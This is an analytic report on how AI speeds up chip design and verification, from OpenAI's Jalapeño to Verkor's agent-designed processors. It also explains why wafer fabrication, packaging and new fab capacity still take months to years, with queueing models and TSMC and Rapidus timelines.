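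A faster loop also let the team postpone decisions. According to ServeTheHome, the team made major changes up to the day of the RTL freeze, when it stopped changing the logic. Postponing decisions helps when a chip has to run models that don't exist yet, because designers who can still change the architecture a few months before tape-out don't have to guess as far ahead as those who must settle it two years before.

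OpenAI has published more figures on how much AI improved the chip than on how much time it saved. AI assistance shrank the matrix engine, which does most of the multiplication, by 10%, and another group of arithmetic units by 8%. OpenAI also reported a 56% improvement over a human baseline on one multiplication circuit. Brockman said the models found improvements that would have taken human designers weeks, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. But if the team would otherwise have skipped those improvements to meet its deadline, AI made the chip better without making tape-out earlier. That would still help a feedback loop in which AI improves the chips it runs on, because each round would bring a larger gain.

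### Bring-up and revisions

AI has probably made a bigger difference to the software side of bring-up. A new chip needs its own kernels, the small programs that do a model's basic calculations, and engineers traditionally tune them by hand. OpenAI used Codex to get three open-weight models, which anyone can download, running at high performance within two months, although none was in its original production plan. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those OpenAI's experts had written. At some settings, Shan and colleagues saw the chip's throughput more than double in less than two weeks.

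Software work can also start before the silicon arrives. OpenAI has a simulator that predicts the chip's measured performance to within 5%, so engineers and agents can test kernels without waiting for hardware. Nvidia uses its own supercomputers to simulate new designs, to make sure the first chips work when they come back from the fab, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*.

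A change to the silicon takes much longer. Jalapeño's A0 chips ran AI models at the intended speed and power in June, but OpenAI also produced a revised design, B0, which delivers about 25% more performance per watt. B0 had to go through the fab like any other chip, however quickly AI found the improvement, and it was still in the fab in late August. The A0 chips in OpenAI's laboratory run at 1.70 gigahertz, and OpenAI plans to raise that to 1.80, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

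Verification could therefore save more time after tape-out than before it. If a serious bug survives into A0, the company has to find it, correct it and wait for another set of chips. Jalapeño's first trip through the fab took up to six months from tape-out to bring-up. An AI system that catches such a bug in simulation could save a similar wait, up to two-thirds as long as the nine-month design stage. An extra month of verification would be worthwhile if it reliably prevented one extra trip. The minimum time after tape-out depends on the number of trips, which better thinking can reduce.

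### A processor in 12 hours

Some AI systems have turned a written request into a finished layout without human help, but only for far simpler designs. In December 2025, Verkor gave its agent system, Design Conductor, a 219-word specification for a small processor. Twelve hours later, the system had produced several versions of a complete design in the file format that fabs use for manufacture.

Design Conductor followed much the same steps as a human team. It wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by tracing example instructions through the processor one clock tick at a time. It then coded and tested each module before testing the whole processor against Spike, an existing simulator that reproduces the correct behaviour of any processor of this type. When one test produced a wrong value in the processor's memory, Design Conductor traced the error to instructions that the processor should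 have discarded after a jump but was still carrying out. Once the tests passed, it laid out the chip and changed the logic to make the chip faster.

The result runs at 1.48 gigahertz, somewhat below the specified 1.6, and performs about as well as a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011. No fab has made it. Verkor tested it only in simulation and laid it out with an academic design kit, which imitates a 7-nanometre manufacturing process but doesn't match any real factory's, according to TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*.

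The most obvious difference between this processor and a frontier chip is size. The processor occupies 2,809 square micrometres without its cache memory. Tom's Hardware estimated from a photograph that Jalapeño's main die covers about 840 square millimetres, which is enough room for roughly 300,000 such processors. Jalapeño also has to work with stacks of high-speed memory, a separate communications chip and up to 2,047 other Jalapeños.

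The two projects also differed in how much the designers knew at the start. Verkor's specification had to be very precise and measurable. *An agent autonomously builds a 1.5 GHz Linux-capable RISC-V* quotes a passage from the paper saying that Design Conductor sometimes produced a significantly worse processor when the specification left out a target for the average number of clock ticks per instruction. OpenAI's engineers began Jalapeño without a complete specification and worked it out as they designed, simulated and measured. Some people in the industry also objected that the AI models used by Design Conductor may have seen open-source processors of the same type in their training data, an objection Verkor calls specious.

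Its second system, tested with models released in April 2026, partly answers that objection. Design Conductor 2.0 spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method of compressing the working memory of language models. Google announced the method on 24 March 2026, and Verkor published its design on 7 May, a little over six weeks later. As far as Verkor knows, no one had built hardware for TurboQuant before, so there was no finished design to copy. The request was also looser and let the system choose the accelerator's structure.

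The accelerator is still small. It would occupy an estimated 5.7 square millimetres in an older 16-nanometre process, less than 1% of the area of Jalapeño's main die. Verkor fitted the design to an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, rather than having it fabricated. The system was also instructed to skip error handling, which a commercial chip would almost certainly need.

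Computing power was already starting to limit the 80-hour project. Verkor had few simulation servers, so it could test the accelerator with a full language model only on a very short text of 64 tokens. Verkor suggests that a server farm or specialised hardware could handle longer texts, such as one of 32,000 tokens. Verifying a frontier chip takes far more simulation than this project did, and an automated researcher that proposes designs faster will need even more.

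### What the headline speedups compare

Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* compares Verkor's 12-hour design time with the usual 18 to 36 months and describes the difference as orders of magnitude. But the longer figure is for a commercial chip that hundreds of engineers work on. A fairer baseline would be the time a few engineers need to design a similarly simple processor with the same simulator and design kit.

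Chinese researchers made a similar claim in 2023, when they said they had used AI to design a processor in under five hours, about 1,000 times faster than a human team (RISC-V International, *Chinese Researchers Used AI to Design RISC-V CPU in Under 5 Hours*, 2023). Their baseline was the time a human team would supposedly have needed for a comparable design, and the processor performed about as well as an Intel i486 from 1989. Two years later, with much better AI, Jalapeño still took nine months.

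Electronic Specifier's *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* reports that the ChipStack AI Super Agent now works at "Level 5 autonomy", meaning that it can carry out complex design and verification work independently. The vendor's claim describes how much supervision the tool needs. It doesn't include a baseline design time in months, so we can't use it to calculate how much time the tool saves.

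A better test will be whether OpenAI's next chip takes less time than its first. In August the company described its second generation as "deep in development" and its third as "taking shape". HotHardware reports that the next version is due in 2028, with yearly updates after that. A company can release a chip every year even if each takes longer than a year to design, because generations can overlap. By Little's law, a company that releases one chip a year and spends 34 months on each has about three in progress at any time, which is how many OpenAI has now.

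Overlapping the design of successive chips lets a company release them more often, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to apply lessons from one chip to another. OpenAI won't learn how Jalapeño performs in volume until late 2027, when its successor will probably be close to finished. If engineers started a new design from those lessons in December 2027 and kept to Jalapeño's schedule, the chip would first go into use in October 2029. If design took no time, that date would be January 2029.

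## Why does a wafer spend months in the fab, and could it take weeks?

A chip that took no time to design would still have to go through the fab. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, said that turning a blank wafer into finished circuits took 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips and 12 weeks on average for all chips (quoted by EmbeddedRelated). *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a typical time of 120 days for the newest generation, known as 2-nanometre. That figure comes from Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that promises to do the job in 50 days and so benefits if its rivals look slow. But 120 days is about 17 weeks, in the middle of the trade body's range.

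Machines work on the wafer for only a small part of those months. The rest of the time it sits in a box, waiting.

### One layer after another

Wafers usually travel in lots of 25. Each lot has its own sealed box, and overhead vehicles carry the boxes between machines on rails that can be ten kilometres long in a large fab.

The fab builds the chip in layers. A typical layer begins with cleaning. One machine then deposits a thin film of metal or insulator, and another coats the film with photoresist, a material that reacts to light. A lithography machine, or scanner, shines ultraviolet light through a mask to print the layer's pattern in the photoresist. A developer washes away part of the photoresist, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the photoresist no longer covers it. The fab strips off the remaining photoresist, cleans the wafer and inspects the result. Some layers also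 need an implanter, which shoots ions into the silicon, or several hours in a furnace. Then the lot goes back for the next layer, often to the same machines, where lots at other stages are already waiting.

Engineers call one pass through this cycle a mask layer and usually measure a fab's speed in days per mask layer. The trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2017 that fabs averaged 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best took 0.8. The table combines that average with the magazine's mask counts for successive generations of chips.

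| Generation | Mask layers | Days in the fab at 1 day per layer | Days in the fab at 1.5 days per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40–50 | 40–50 | 60–75 |
| 14 and 10 nm | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| 7 nm, without EUV | 80–85 | 80–85 | 120–128 |
| 5 nm, without EUV | About 100 | 100 | 150 |

The mask counts in the table are approximate. A Samsung director said in 2016 that chips had already reached 40 mask layers at 45 and 40 nanometres, an earlier generation than 28, and that some 7-nanometre chips might need 90. The count depends on the kind of chip as well as its generation. One older 90-nanometre process for microcontrollers used 55 masks, more than the table gives for 28 nanometres.

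Estimates of the time per layer disagree more. An executive at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries gave 1.5 days in 2017, a Qualcomm engineer gave 1.5 to 2 days in 2019, and a 2010 survey of fabs using modern 300-millimetre wafers found 2.5 days. EmbeddedRelated, which collected these estimates, puts the figure at one to two days, with the upper end more likely. *Understanding Lead Times*, a newer guide from the component suppliers' association ECIA, gives 1 to 1.5 days, but its wording is almost the same as the 2017 article's, so it adds no independent evidence. If a 2-nanometre chip has about 100 mask layers, 120 days works out at 1.2 days per layer. Fabs keep their actual cycle times secret, so it is hard to be more precise.

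Fabs don't seem to have become much faster per layer. In 2000, Robert Leachman and David Hodges of the University of California, Berkeley, reported a benchmark of 1.4 days per layer at full volume. In 2017, Leachman gave Semiconductor Engineering a range of 1 to 1.5 days. Machines improved a lot between those dates, but Leachman says chips grew more complex even faster. The 6502, a processor from 1975, needed only seven masks and spent two to eight weeks in the fab.

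### How EUV changes the count

The bottom two rows of the table are forecasts for fabs that kept using 193-nanometre light. Its wavelength is too long to print the finest patterns in one exposure, so engineers split a layer's pattern between two or more masks and print them one after another. Using two masks, known as double patterning, roughly doubles the time a layer takes, because the lot has to repeat the exposure, etching and stripping. Four-fold patterning with three further masks to cut the lines can need 60 operations for a single layer.

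Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can often print the same pattern in one exposure. ASML, which makes the EUV machines, expected them to save at least a month at 7 nanometres. A wafer that needs one exposure instead of three skips two rounds of coating, etching and cleaning, along with the queues for each, so it can finish sooner even if the exposure itself is slower. One reader of Semiconductor Engineering objected that an EUV machine then handled about 1,000 wafers a day, compared with 5,000 for an older scanner. This lower throughput cancels the saving only if the fab buys too few EUV machines and a long queue forms in front of them.

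EUV lowered the number of exposures needed for a given generation of chips, but the patterns have kept shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reports that, according to the Belgian research institute imec, the finest layers at 1.4 nanometres will again need several exposures unless fabs buy a new kind of EUV machine with stronger optics.

### How much of the time is waiting

A wafer with 100 layers, at 1.5 days per layer, spends 150 days in the fab. The X-factor is this cycle time divided by the time the wafer would need if it never waited. With an X-factor of 4, the wafer spends 37.5 of those days being processed and 112.5 waiting.

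An X-factor of 4 is a reasonable middle value. In *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time (which process steps?)*, a thread on the industry forum SemiWiki, jms_embedded found values of 3 to 5 in published papers and calculated that processing takes 5 to 16 hours per layer. The example's 37.5 days come to nine hours per layer, within that range. A reader of Semiconductor Engineering says that fabs often aim for an X-factor between 2 and 3.

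Even the nine hours include some waiting. A scanner may need only a minute per wafer, but Leachman says 45 minutes can pass between the start of a lot and the moment the robot can take it away, because no wafer leaves until all 25 have finished. Machines therefore work on any single wafer for an even smaller share of the time than they work on the lot. An anonymous participant in the SemiWiki discussion estimated the share for a single wafer at below 5%, or at most about a week of the 150 days, which fits Leachman's example.

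The X-factor depends mainly on how busy the machines are and how irregularly the work reaches them. The queueing formula that Chance and Robinson use for a single machine covers one special case, in which every job takes the same time. John Kingman, a British mathematician, published a more general approximation in 1961. For one machine, it gives

X = 1 + ((cₐ² + cₛ²) / 2) × u / (1 − u)

Here u is utilisation, the fraction of the time that the machine is busy. The two c's measure irregularity, as a standard deviation divided by an average: cₐ for the time between arriving lots and cₛ for the time it takes to process one. If everything ran like clockwork, both would be zero, X would be 1 and no lot would ever wait. If both equal 1, which is the usual assumption for random arrivals and very uneven jobs, the formula reduces to

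X = 1 / (1 − u)

The table applies this to the wafer that needs 37.5 days of processing.

| Utilisation | X-factor | Days in the fab | Output (75% utilisation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 75 | 67 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 150 | 100 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 250 | 113 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 375 | 120 |

Cutting utilisation from 75% to 50% halves the cycle time but reduces output by a third. A fab that has paid for its machines will rarely accept that, especially when customers want every wafer it can make. High demand for AI chips therefore tends to make each one take longer to produce. ECIA notes that days per layer increase when fabs run at capacity.

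### What the simple formula leaves out

At 85% utilisation, which is roughly what fab planners aim for, the formula gives an X-factor of 6.7, well above the values that fabs report. The gap is partly because fabs have several machines of each kind. Lots waiting in one queue can go to whichever machine becomes free, so a single slow job doesn't block all the lots behind it. With the same random arrivals and uneven jobs, two machines that share a queue at 85% utilisation have an X-factor of 3.6, and four have about 2.1. But a machine can share the queue only if the fab has approved it for that step. FabTime (2023), which makes software for fabs, recommends at least two approved machines for every step and ideally three or four.

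Batching adds to the delays. A furnace may process several lots together, so the first lot to arrive waits for the others, and later all of them reach the next machine at the same time. Long breakdowns also cause delays that continue after the repair, because the queue that built up remains. The overhead vehicles can fail too, and one consultant told FabTime that a jam of a few minutes on the track can lead to hours of lost production.

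INFICON's *Rethinking Cycle Time Drivers in High-Mix Semiconductor Fabs* (2026) compares the theory with about 2,200 weekly observations of different types of equipment, recorded over a year and a half in a working fab. Variation in processing time had the strongest relationship with cycle time, but the correlation was only 0.13 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Utilisation had a correlation of −0.10, so busier equipment tended to have slightly shorter cycle times, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

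This is weak evidence that crowding is harmless. INFICON, which sells monitoring systems to fabs, explains that some machines get more staff when they become busy, which hides the effect of crowding. Its data also lacked transport times and details of how full the batches were. A correlation of 0.13 leaves more than 98% of the variation unexplained. The study does show that a simple formula is a poor guide to individual groups of machines, where the correlation between variable processing times and cycle time ranged from −0.24 to 0.83.

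Regardless of these details, Little's law says that the average time a lot spends in the fab equals the number of lots inside divided by the rate at which they are finished. In an example from KLA-Tencor, which makes inspection equipment, a fab contains 12,000 lots and finishes 4,000 a month, so each lot takes three months. To finish a lot in six weeks at the same output, the fab would have to hold only 6,000 lots. But queues keep machines supplied with wafers when something upstream breaks down, so removing the other 6,000 lots would leave some machines idle and reduce output unless the flow also became steadier.

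### Jumping the queue

A customer can pay for a hot lot, which goes to the front of every queue. A participant in the SemiWiki discussion had seen data showing that hot lots save at least 30 days. In another discussion on the forum, *Durations of process steps?*, someone describes a top-priority lot of 5-nanometre chips that took about two months, whereas a normal lot with 100 layers would take 100 to 150 days.

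Hot lots delay the other lots in the fab. FabTime describes two hot lots arriving at a group of scanners within an hour, when about 25 lots are already waiting. One hot lot occupies a machine for 0.8 hours and the other for 0.5, so each of the 25 lots waits an extra 1.3 hours. That adds up to more than 30 hours of delay in total at a single step, and a hot lot does the same at hundreds of steps. Some fabs also keep a machine idle until the hot lot arrives, which delays other customers and reduces output. On SemiWiki, someone familiar with fabs said that for one lot that gains 30 days, tens of others lose a few days each.

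The top-priority service reportedly cost about $250,000 a day. Another participant doubted that the disruption is that expensive and thought production teams set high prices to discourage requests. Either way, a fab can give top priority to only a few lots, because no lot benefits if they all have it.

Hot lots are therefore much more useful for testing a new chip than for producing it in volume. A company needs only a few wafers to test whether a design like Jalapeño works, and can get them perhaps two months sooner as a hot lot, but an order for a hundred thousand chips has to move at the normal speed.

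### Rapidus and single wafers

Rapidus has built its business plan around speed. At its fab in Hokkaido it aims to make 2-nanometre chips in 50 days instead of the usual 120, and hot lots (priority batches) in 15, according to van Gerven. If the chips have about 100 mask layers, 50 days means half a day per layer, faster than the best fabs in 2017. At the same layer count, the 15-day target allows only 3.6 hours per layer. That is less than the 5 to 16 hours of processing in the SemiWiki estimate, so Rapidus would have to shorten the processing even if it got rid of the queues.

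Rapidus plans to shorten wafers' time in the fab by processing each one individually. Scanners already work this way, but cleaning baths can hold an entire lot and furnaces can hold several. If a fab replaces them with machines that handle one wafer at a time, no lot has to wait for a batch to fill. Moving wafers in smaller groups would save more time. In Leachman's example, a lot of 25 wafers spends 45 minutes at the scanner, roughly 25 of them because the wafers enter a minute apart. A wafer travelling alone would be through in about 20 minutes. Rapidus is also introducing a transport system modelled on automated warehouses, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025*.

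Single-wafer processing should also help engineers learn faster. They can try only one setting per batch in a furnace that treats a hundred wafers together, but they can adjust a single-wafer machine after each wafer. Rapidus (2025) presents this as one of the main advantages of its fab, and Ishimaru, who works at Rapidus, promises 100 times as much data from the silicon in a slide presentation. Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* reports that Rapidus wants to reach commercial yield (the share of chips that work) in three to six months, compared with about a year for advanced chips elsewhere.

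The disadvantage of processing wafers singly is lower throughput. A furnace that takes four hours for 100 wafers finishes 25 an hour, while a single-wafer machine would have to finish one every 2.4 minutes to keep up. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* warns that some machines will process fewer wafers, that production will cost more and that cycle times could get longer. By Kingman's formula, cycle times would get longer if Rapidus bought too few of the slower machines and had to keep them nearly always busy.

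The results so far don't settle the matter. Rapidus put its first lot into the fab on 16 June 2025 and had working transistors by 10 July. Converge Digest describes this as 12 days, but the dates it lists are 24 days apart. Engineers can measure a transistor without most of a finished chip's wiring, so the 24 days can't be compared with the 50-day target. Rapidus did not say how many chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025), and by July 2026 it had not published a yield or signed a customer for large volumes.

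On 3 December 2026, Rapidus delayed some of its advanced chips to the financial year ending in March 2029 or later. A spokesperson explained that AI was advancing so quickly that potential customers kept asking for more demanding chips, according to 凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). The delayed chips are the high-performance ones for AI data centres, according to Faisal's *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (2026). Simpler chips should still go into production between October 2027 and March 2028, and outsiders probably won't be able to check the 50-day figure before then.

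### Masks, packaging and memory

The fab can't print a layer until it has the mask. A survey that Semiconductor Engineering quoted in 2017 found that mask shops took an average of 7.3 days to make and ship a mask for a 28-nanometre chip, and expected 9.5 days at 10 and 7 nanometres. Much of this time is physical processing, because an electron beam has to draw the pattern. A conventional machine takes about 30 hours to draw a complicated mask, and a newer one with 262,144 beams takes 10. Even at 10 hours each, one machine would take almost six weeks to draw 100 masks, so a mask shop has to use several machines at once or send the masks in the order the fab needs them.

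After the wafer leaves the fab, technicians still have to test each chip with fine probes, saw the wafer apart, discard the failures, package the good chips and test them again. The Semiconductor Industry Association allowed up to six weeks for assembly, packaging and testing in 2021, and ECIA allows four to eight. Some of that time is also spent waiting. Pericom, a maker of simpler chips, said in 2013 that it could turn stored wafers into finished products in three weeks or less.

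Packaging an AI chip is more complex than usual because the factory has to mount the processor next to stacks of high-speed memory and join them with very fine wiring. The memory is also built in many layers, at other fabs. ECIA lists the most advanced memory, like the fastest processors, among the products with more than 100 layers. The memory and processor can be made at the same time, but packaging can't start until both have arrived, so finishing the processor a month sooner doesn't help if the memory is late.

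### The order comes first

The customer's wait also starts months before the wafer enters the fab. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, asks customers how many wafers they will need each quarter, allocates its capacity and then requires payment to lock in the schedule. In early 2026, payment was due about six months before manufacture began, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*. Fabrication and packaging then took another four to six months, so a customer had to commit up to a year before delivery.

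Getting a production slot could take even longer. Culpium, citing unnamed sources, reported that TSMC was urging customers to apply for 2-nanometre capacity as far ahead as the second quarter of 2027, and that larger customers were booking two to three years ahead. This is consistent with what Nvidia told investors that week about customers planning several years ahead to secure supply.

| Stage | Start and end | Duration | Date of the figure | Main kind of time |
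|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved slot | Payment deadline to start of manufacture | About 6 months | Early 2026 | Queueing |
| Mask | Order to shipment of one mask, 10 and 7 nm | 9.5 days | 2017 forecast | Physical processing |
| Fab | Blank wafer to finished wafer, advanced chip | 14–20 weeks | 2021 | Queueing |
| Assembly and test | Finished wafer to finished chip | Up to 6 weeks | 2021 | Queueing and physical processing |
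| Fab and packaging at TSMC | Start of manufacture to packaged chip | 4–6 months | Early 2026 | Queueing |

The Semiconductor Industry Association described its total of up to 26 weeks as the lead time, from order to delivery. EmbeddedRelated points out that this is really the cycle time, from blank wafer to finished chip. The lead time can be much longer, as at TSMC, or much shorter if the supplier has finished chips in stock, which it won't for a brand-new AI chip.

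### What AI could shorten

Decisions take up very little of a wafer's time in the fab. If every decision were instant and nothing else changed, the 150-day wafer would still take close to 150 days. The main exception is a hold, when a lot stops because a measurement looks wrong and someone has to decide what to do. In a FabTime poll of 55 people, holds ranked second as a cause of variability, behind product mix. An AI system that could judge the measurement immediately would remove part of that wait, but not the time needed for any repair or extra test.

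An automated researcher could do more by making the flow steadier. It could predict which machines are about to fail, move maintenance to quiet periods, form better batches and send lots where they will keep the next machine supplied. These measures would reduce cₐ and cₛ in Kingman's formula. At 75% utilisation, halving the term (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 from 1 to 0.5 lowers the X-factor from 4 to 2.5 and the cycle time from 150 days to 94, without loss of output. This would probably be hard to achieve, because fabs have used software to dispatch and schedule lots for many years, which AI would have to improve on, and because some of the irregularity comes from customers who order many different products.

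Even if better scheduling removed all the waiting, a wafer would still need 37.5 days of processing, or a little over five weeks. An exposure needs a certain dose of light, a furnace has to heat and cool without cracking the wafers, and atomic layer deposition builds up a film roughly one layer of atoms at a time. Engineers can also change the machine or the recipe. Some equipment makers combine deposition and etching in one machine, which removes the queue between them. But getting an advanced chip through in two or three weeks would require redesigning the steps themselves so that processing takes less time.

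Good design can sometimes avoid part of the fabrication process. Chipmakers store some wafers partway through, typically before the last metal layers are added, and Pericom could finish such wafers in as little as five weeks. If an AI system finds a way to correct a fault by changing only the wiring, engineers can start from stored wafers that already contain the transistors, but correcting a fault in the transistors requires a new wafer.

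Faster fabrication would also shorten a customer's total wait by a smaller proportion than it shortens the time in the fab. Suppose a volume order takes 11 months, with six before manufacture and five for fabrication and packaging, and the fab accounts for 120 days of those five months. The same reduction in the X-factor, from 4 to 2.5, would save 45 days. The order would then take about nine and a half months, so the customer would get the chips only 1.2 times faster. To shorten the first six months, TSMC would need spare capacity or have to let customers commit later.

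### Short loops

Engineers developing a new manufacturing process use short loops to avoid waiting five months for each result. In a short loop, a test wafer goes through only the steps they want to study. To improve the copper wiring, for example, they can build a few wiring layers on a wafer without transistors, measure the wiring's resistance, change the recipe and try again.

In the 100-layer example, a short loop of five layers would take seven and a half days at normal priority, or about two days if the wafer never waited. At normal priority, a team could run almost 50 short loops a year, compared with two or three full flows. Faster thinking also matters more for short loops. If engineers need three days to analyse a two-day experiment and plan the next, an automated researcher that did this instantly would make each round 2.5 times faster. With the full flow, saving the same three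 days would shorten a 153-day round by only about 2%.

But a short loop can't show how the layers affect one another. A late furnace step may damage something that worked well when engineers tested it separately, and they discover this only on a wafer that has gone through both steps. Rapidus seems to have had this problem. Its transistors worked in July 2025, but in November 2026 Shilov reported that the company was having trouble combining them into SRAM, the fast memory inside almost every processor (*Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). Faisal writes that the company had missed a target for working memory cells that summer. To test a memory cell, engineers need transistors, contacts and wiring on the same wafer, so each attempt takes longer than a test of the transistor alone.

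## How long does it take to add chip-making capacity?

Once engineers have a working process, the number of chips depends on the capacity to run it. Chipmakers can get more output from existing tools in months, convert or extend an existing fab in probably less than a year and a half, or build a new fab, which takes three to five years to reach full output. TSMC is doing all three at once.

### More chips from existing fabs

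TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources in the Taiwanese press, reports that TSMC was starting nearly 150,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in the first half of 2026 and could reach 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter. That would be a 20% increase in three to nine months. TSMC's new 3-nanometre fabs won't reach volume production before 2027, so the extra wafers have to come from buildings it already has.

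Part of the increase comes from running the machines harder. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines above 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC was also sending wafers to other fabs for some layers. It gains a little more capacity by using AI to choose machine settings and decide when a machine really needs cleaning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. But these gains are limited, and by Kingman's formula wafers wait longer as machines get busier.

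The rest comes from converting 5-nanometre lines, which is fairly cheap because a 3-nanometre line can reuse 85% to 90% of the tools. TSMC has to buy and install the remaining tools, then qualify the whole line for the new process. It hasn't published how long that takes. A new fab in Arizona needs at least 18 months to go from a finished building to volume production, but a conversion should be quicker because most of the tools are already there.

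However, each converted line stops making 5-nanometre chips, which still brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). These chips include Nvidia's Blackwell, which Chiam and colleagues expected to ship in larger numbers in 2026 than the newer Rubin.

AI companies can also get more chips by taking capacity from other customers. If TSMC gave them a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers it had planned for smartphones in 2026, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips, provided there was enough memory and packaging capacity for them. Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share of 3-nanometre output to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, which would leave little more to take.

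### Three new fabs

In April 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp (go from first output to full volume and good yield). *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) quotes him as saying that there are "no shortcuts". Wei didn't define where building ends and ramping begins, so the dates of actual fabs are a useful check on his figures.

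| Milestone | Arizona, first fab (4 nm) | Arizona, second fab (3 nm) | Taichung, first building (1.4 nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction starts | April 2021 | By December 2022 | Late 2025 |
| Building complete | – | By January 2026 | Before April 2027 (planned) |
| Tool installation | From December 2022 | 2026 | – |
| Pilot production | – | – | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| Volume production | Fourth quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | Second half of 2028 (planned) |
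| Construction start to volume | About 3.5 years | More than 4.5 years | About 3 years |

The first Arizona fab took about three and a half years to reach volume production, and its output was still increasing long after that. Tom's Hardware reports that its capacity was due to grow 1.8-fold during 2026. The project will have taken more than five years from groundbreaking to full output, slightly longer than Wei's upper limit. It was TSMC's first advanced fab in the United States, so some of the delay may not recur.

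The second fab looks even slower, but TSMC wasn't always trying to finish it quickly. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the company was bringing production forward because of strong demand. In Japan, work on a second fab stalled before TSMC decided to equip it for 3-nanometre chips instead of older ones. Some of the time in these schedules therefore reflects business decisions about when the extra chips will sell.

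The Taichung schedule comes from supply-chain sources and could slip. If it holds, the building will take about a year and a half to construct, and the whole project will take about three years to reach volume production. That is probably close to the fastest an experienced company can manage in its home country.

Announcements can make construction look faster than it is. In October 2026, TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese news report. That is at most 20 months later, but work doesn't necessarily begin when a fab is announced, and a fab on an established site can share some infrastructure with neighbouring fabs.

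### Building more fabs at once

TSMC has more than doubled its construction pace. It built or converted nine fab phases (separate production units, each roughly a fab in itself) a year in 2025 and 2026, compared with an average of four before. This is a gain in throughput, and Little's law gives a rough idea of whether each project has also become shorter. Wei said in October that nearly 25 projects were under way. At nine a year, that implies

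25 ÷ 9 ≈ 2.8 years per project

which is within his range of two to three years. The two counts may not cover the same things, because the nine include conversions and the 25 include packaging plants. Little's law also assumes a steady flow, while TSMC is starting more projects than it finishes. Still, the simplest reading is that TSMC gets more fabs by working on more sites at once, and that each one takes about as long as before.

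### Where the years go

| Stage | Evidence on duration | Main kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Under 9 months from application to construction, fourth Arizona fab (2026) | Permission |
| Shell and cleanroom | About 1.5 years in Taichung (planned, 2025–2027); up to about 3 years for the second Arizona fab (2022–2026) | Physical processing |
| Tool delivery | 1.5 to 2.5 years for the maker of EUV machines to expand its own output (2026–2028) | Queueing and delivery |
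| Installation and qualification | At least 18 months from finished building to volume, second Arizona fab (2026–2027) | Physical processing and thinking |
| Yield learning and ramp | 1 to 2 years (Wei, April 2026) | Physical processing, queueing and thinking |

The stages overlap, so adding up their durations would overstate the total time. Permits seem to be a small part of the total time. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permission to build its fourth Arizona fab, and later that year Tom's Hardware listed the fab as under construction.

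The shell takes longer because it has to contain a cleanroom, a hall where the air is filtered to keep dust from ruining the wafers. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC couldn't install more 3-nanometre tools because it lacked cleanroom space, a shortage they expected to last two years. Memory makers had the same problem. A company can sometimes avoid this stage by taking over an existing building, as TSMC did when it turned a former display factory into a packaging plant.

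The tools have their own supply chain. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it depends on specialists such as Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers. An analyst on TSMC's July call mentioned that ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028, so ASML needs about two years to increase production.

Tool delivery doesn't have to delay a fab if the owner orders the machines early enough to arrive when the cleanroom is ready. TSMC plans its orders with suppliers well in advance and said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. A new chipmaker has to join the same queue for tools.

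Technicians then connect each machine to power, gases and purified water, and run test wafers until its results match those of the machines already in use. AI has measurably shortened this stage. TSMC used it to compare and adjust large numbers of machine settings, which cut the time needed to validate new tools and reach high-volume manufacturing by more than 20%. TSMC did not say how many months this took without AI. If the whole 18 months in Arizona already reflect a 20% cut, AI would have saved about four and a half months in a project of more than four and a half years.

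### Yield learning

A new fab's first wafers contain many faulty chips, and large AI chips suffer most. If fatal defects land at random, the standard formula for yield is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The table uses illustrative defect rates and compares a small chip with one the size of Jalapeño's main die.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8.4 cm² chip |
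|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 43% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 66% |

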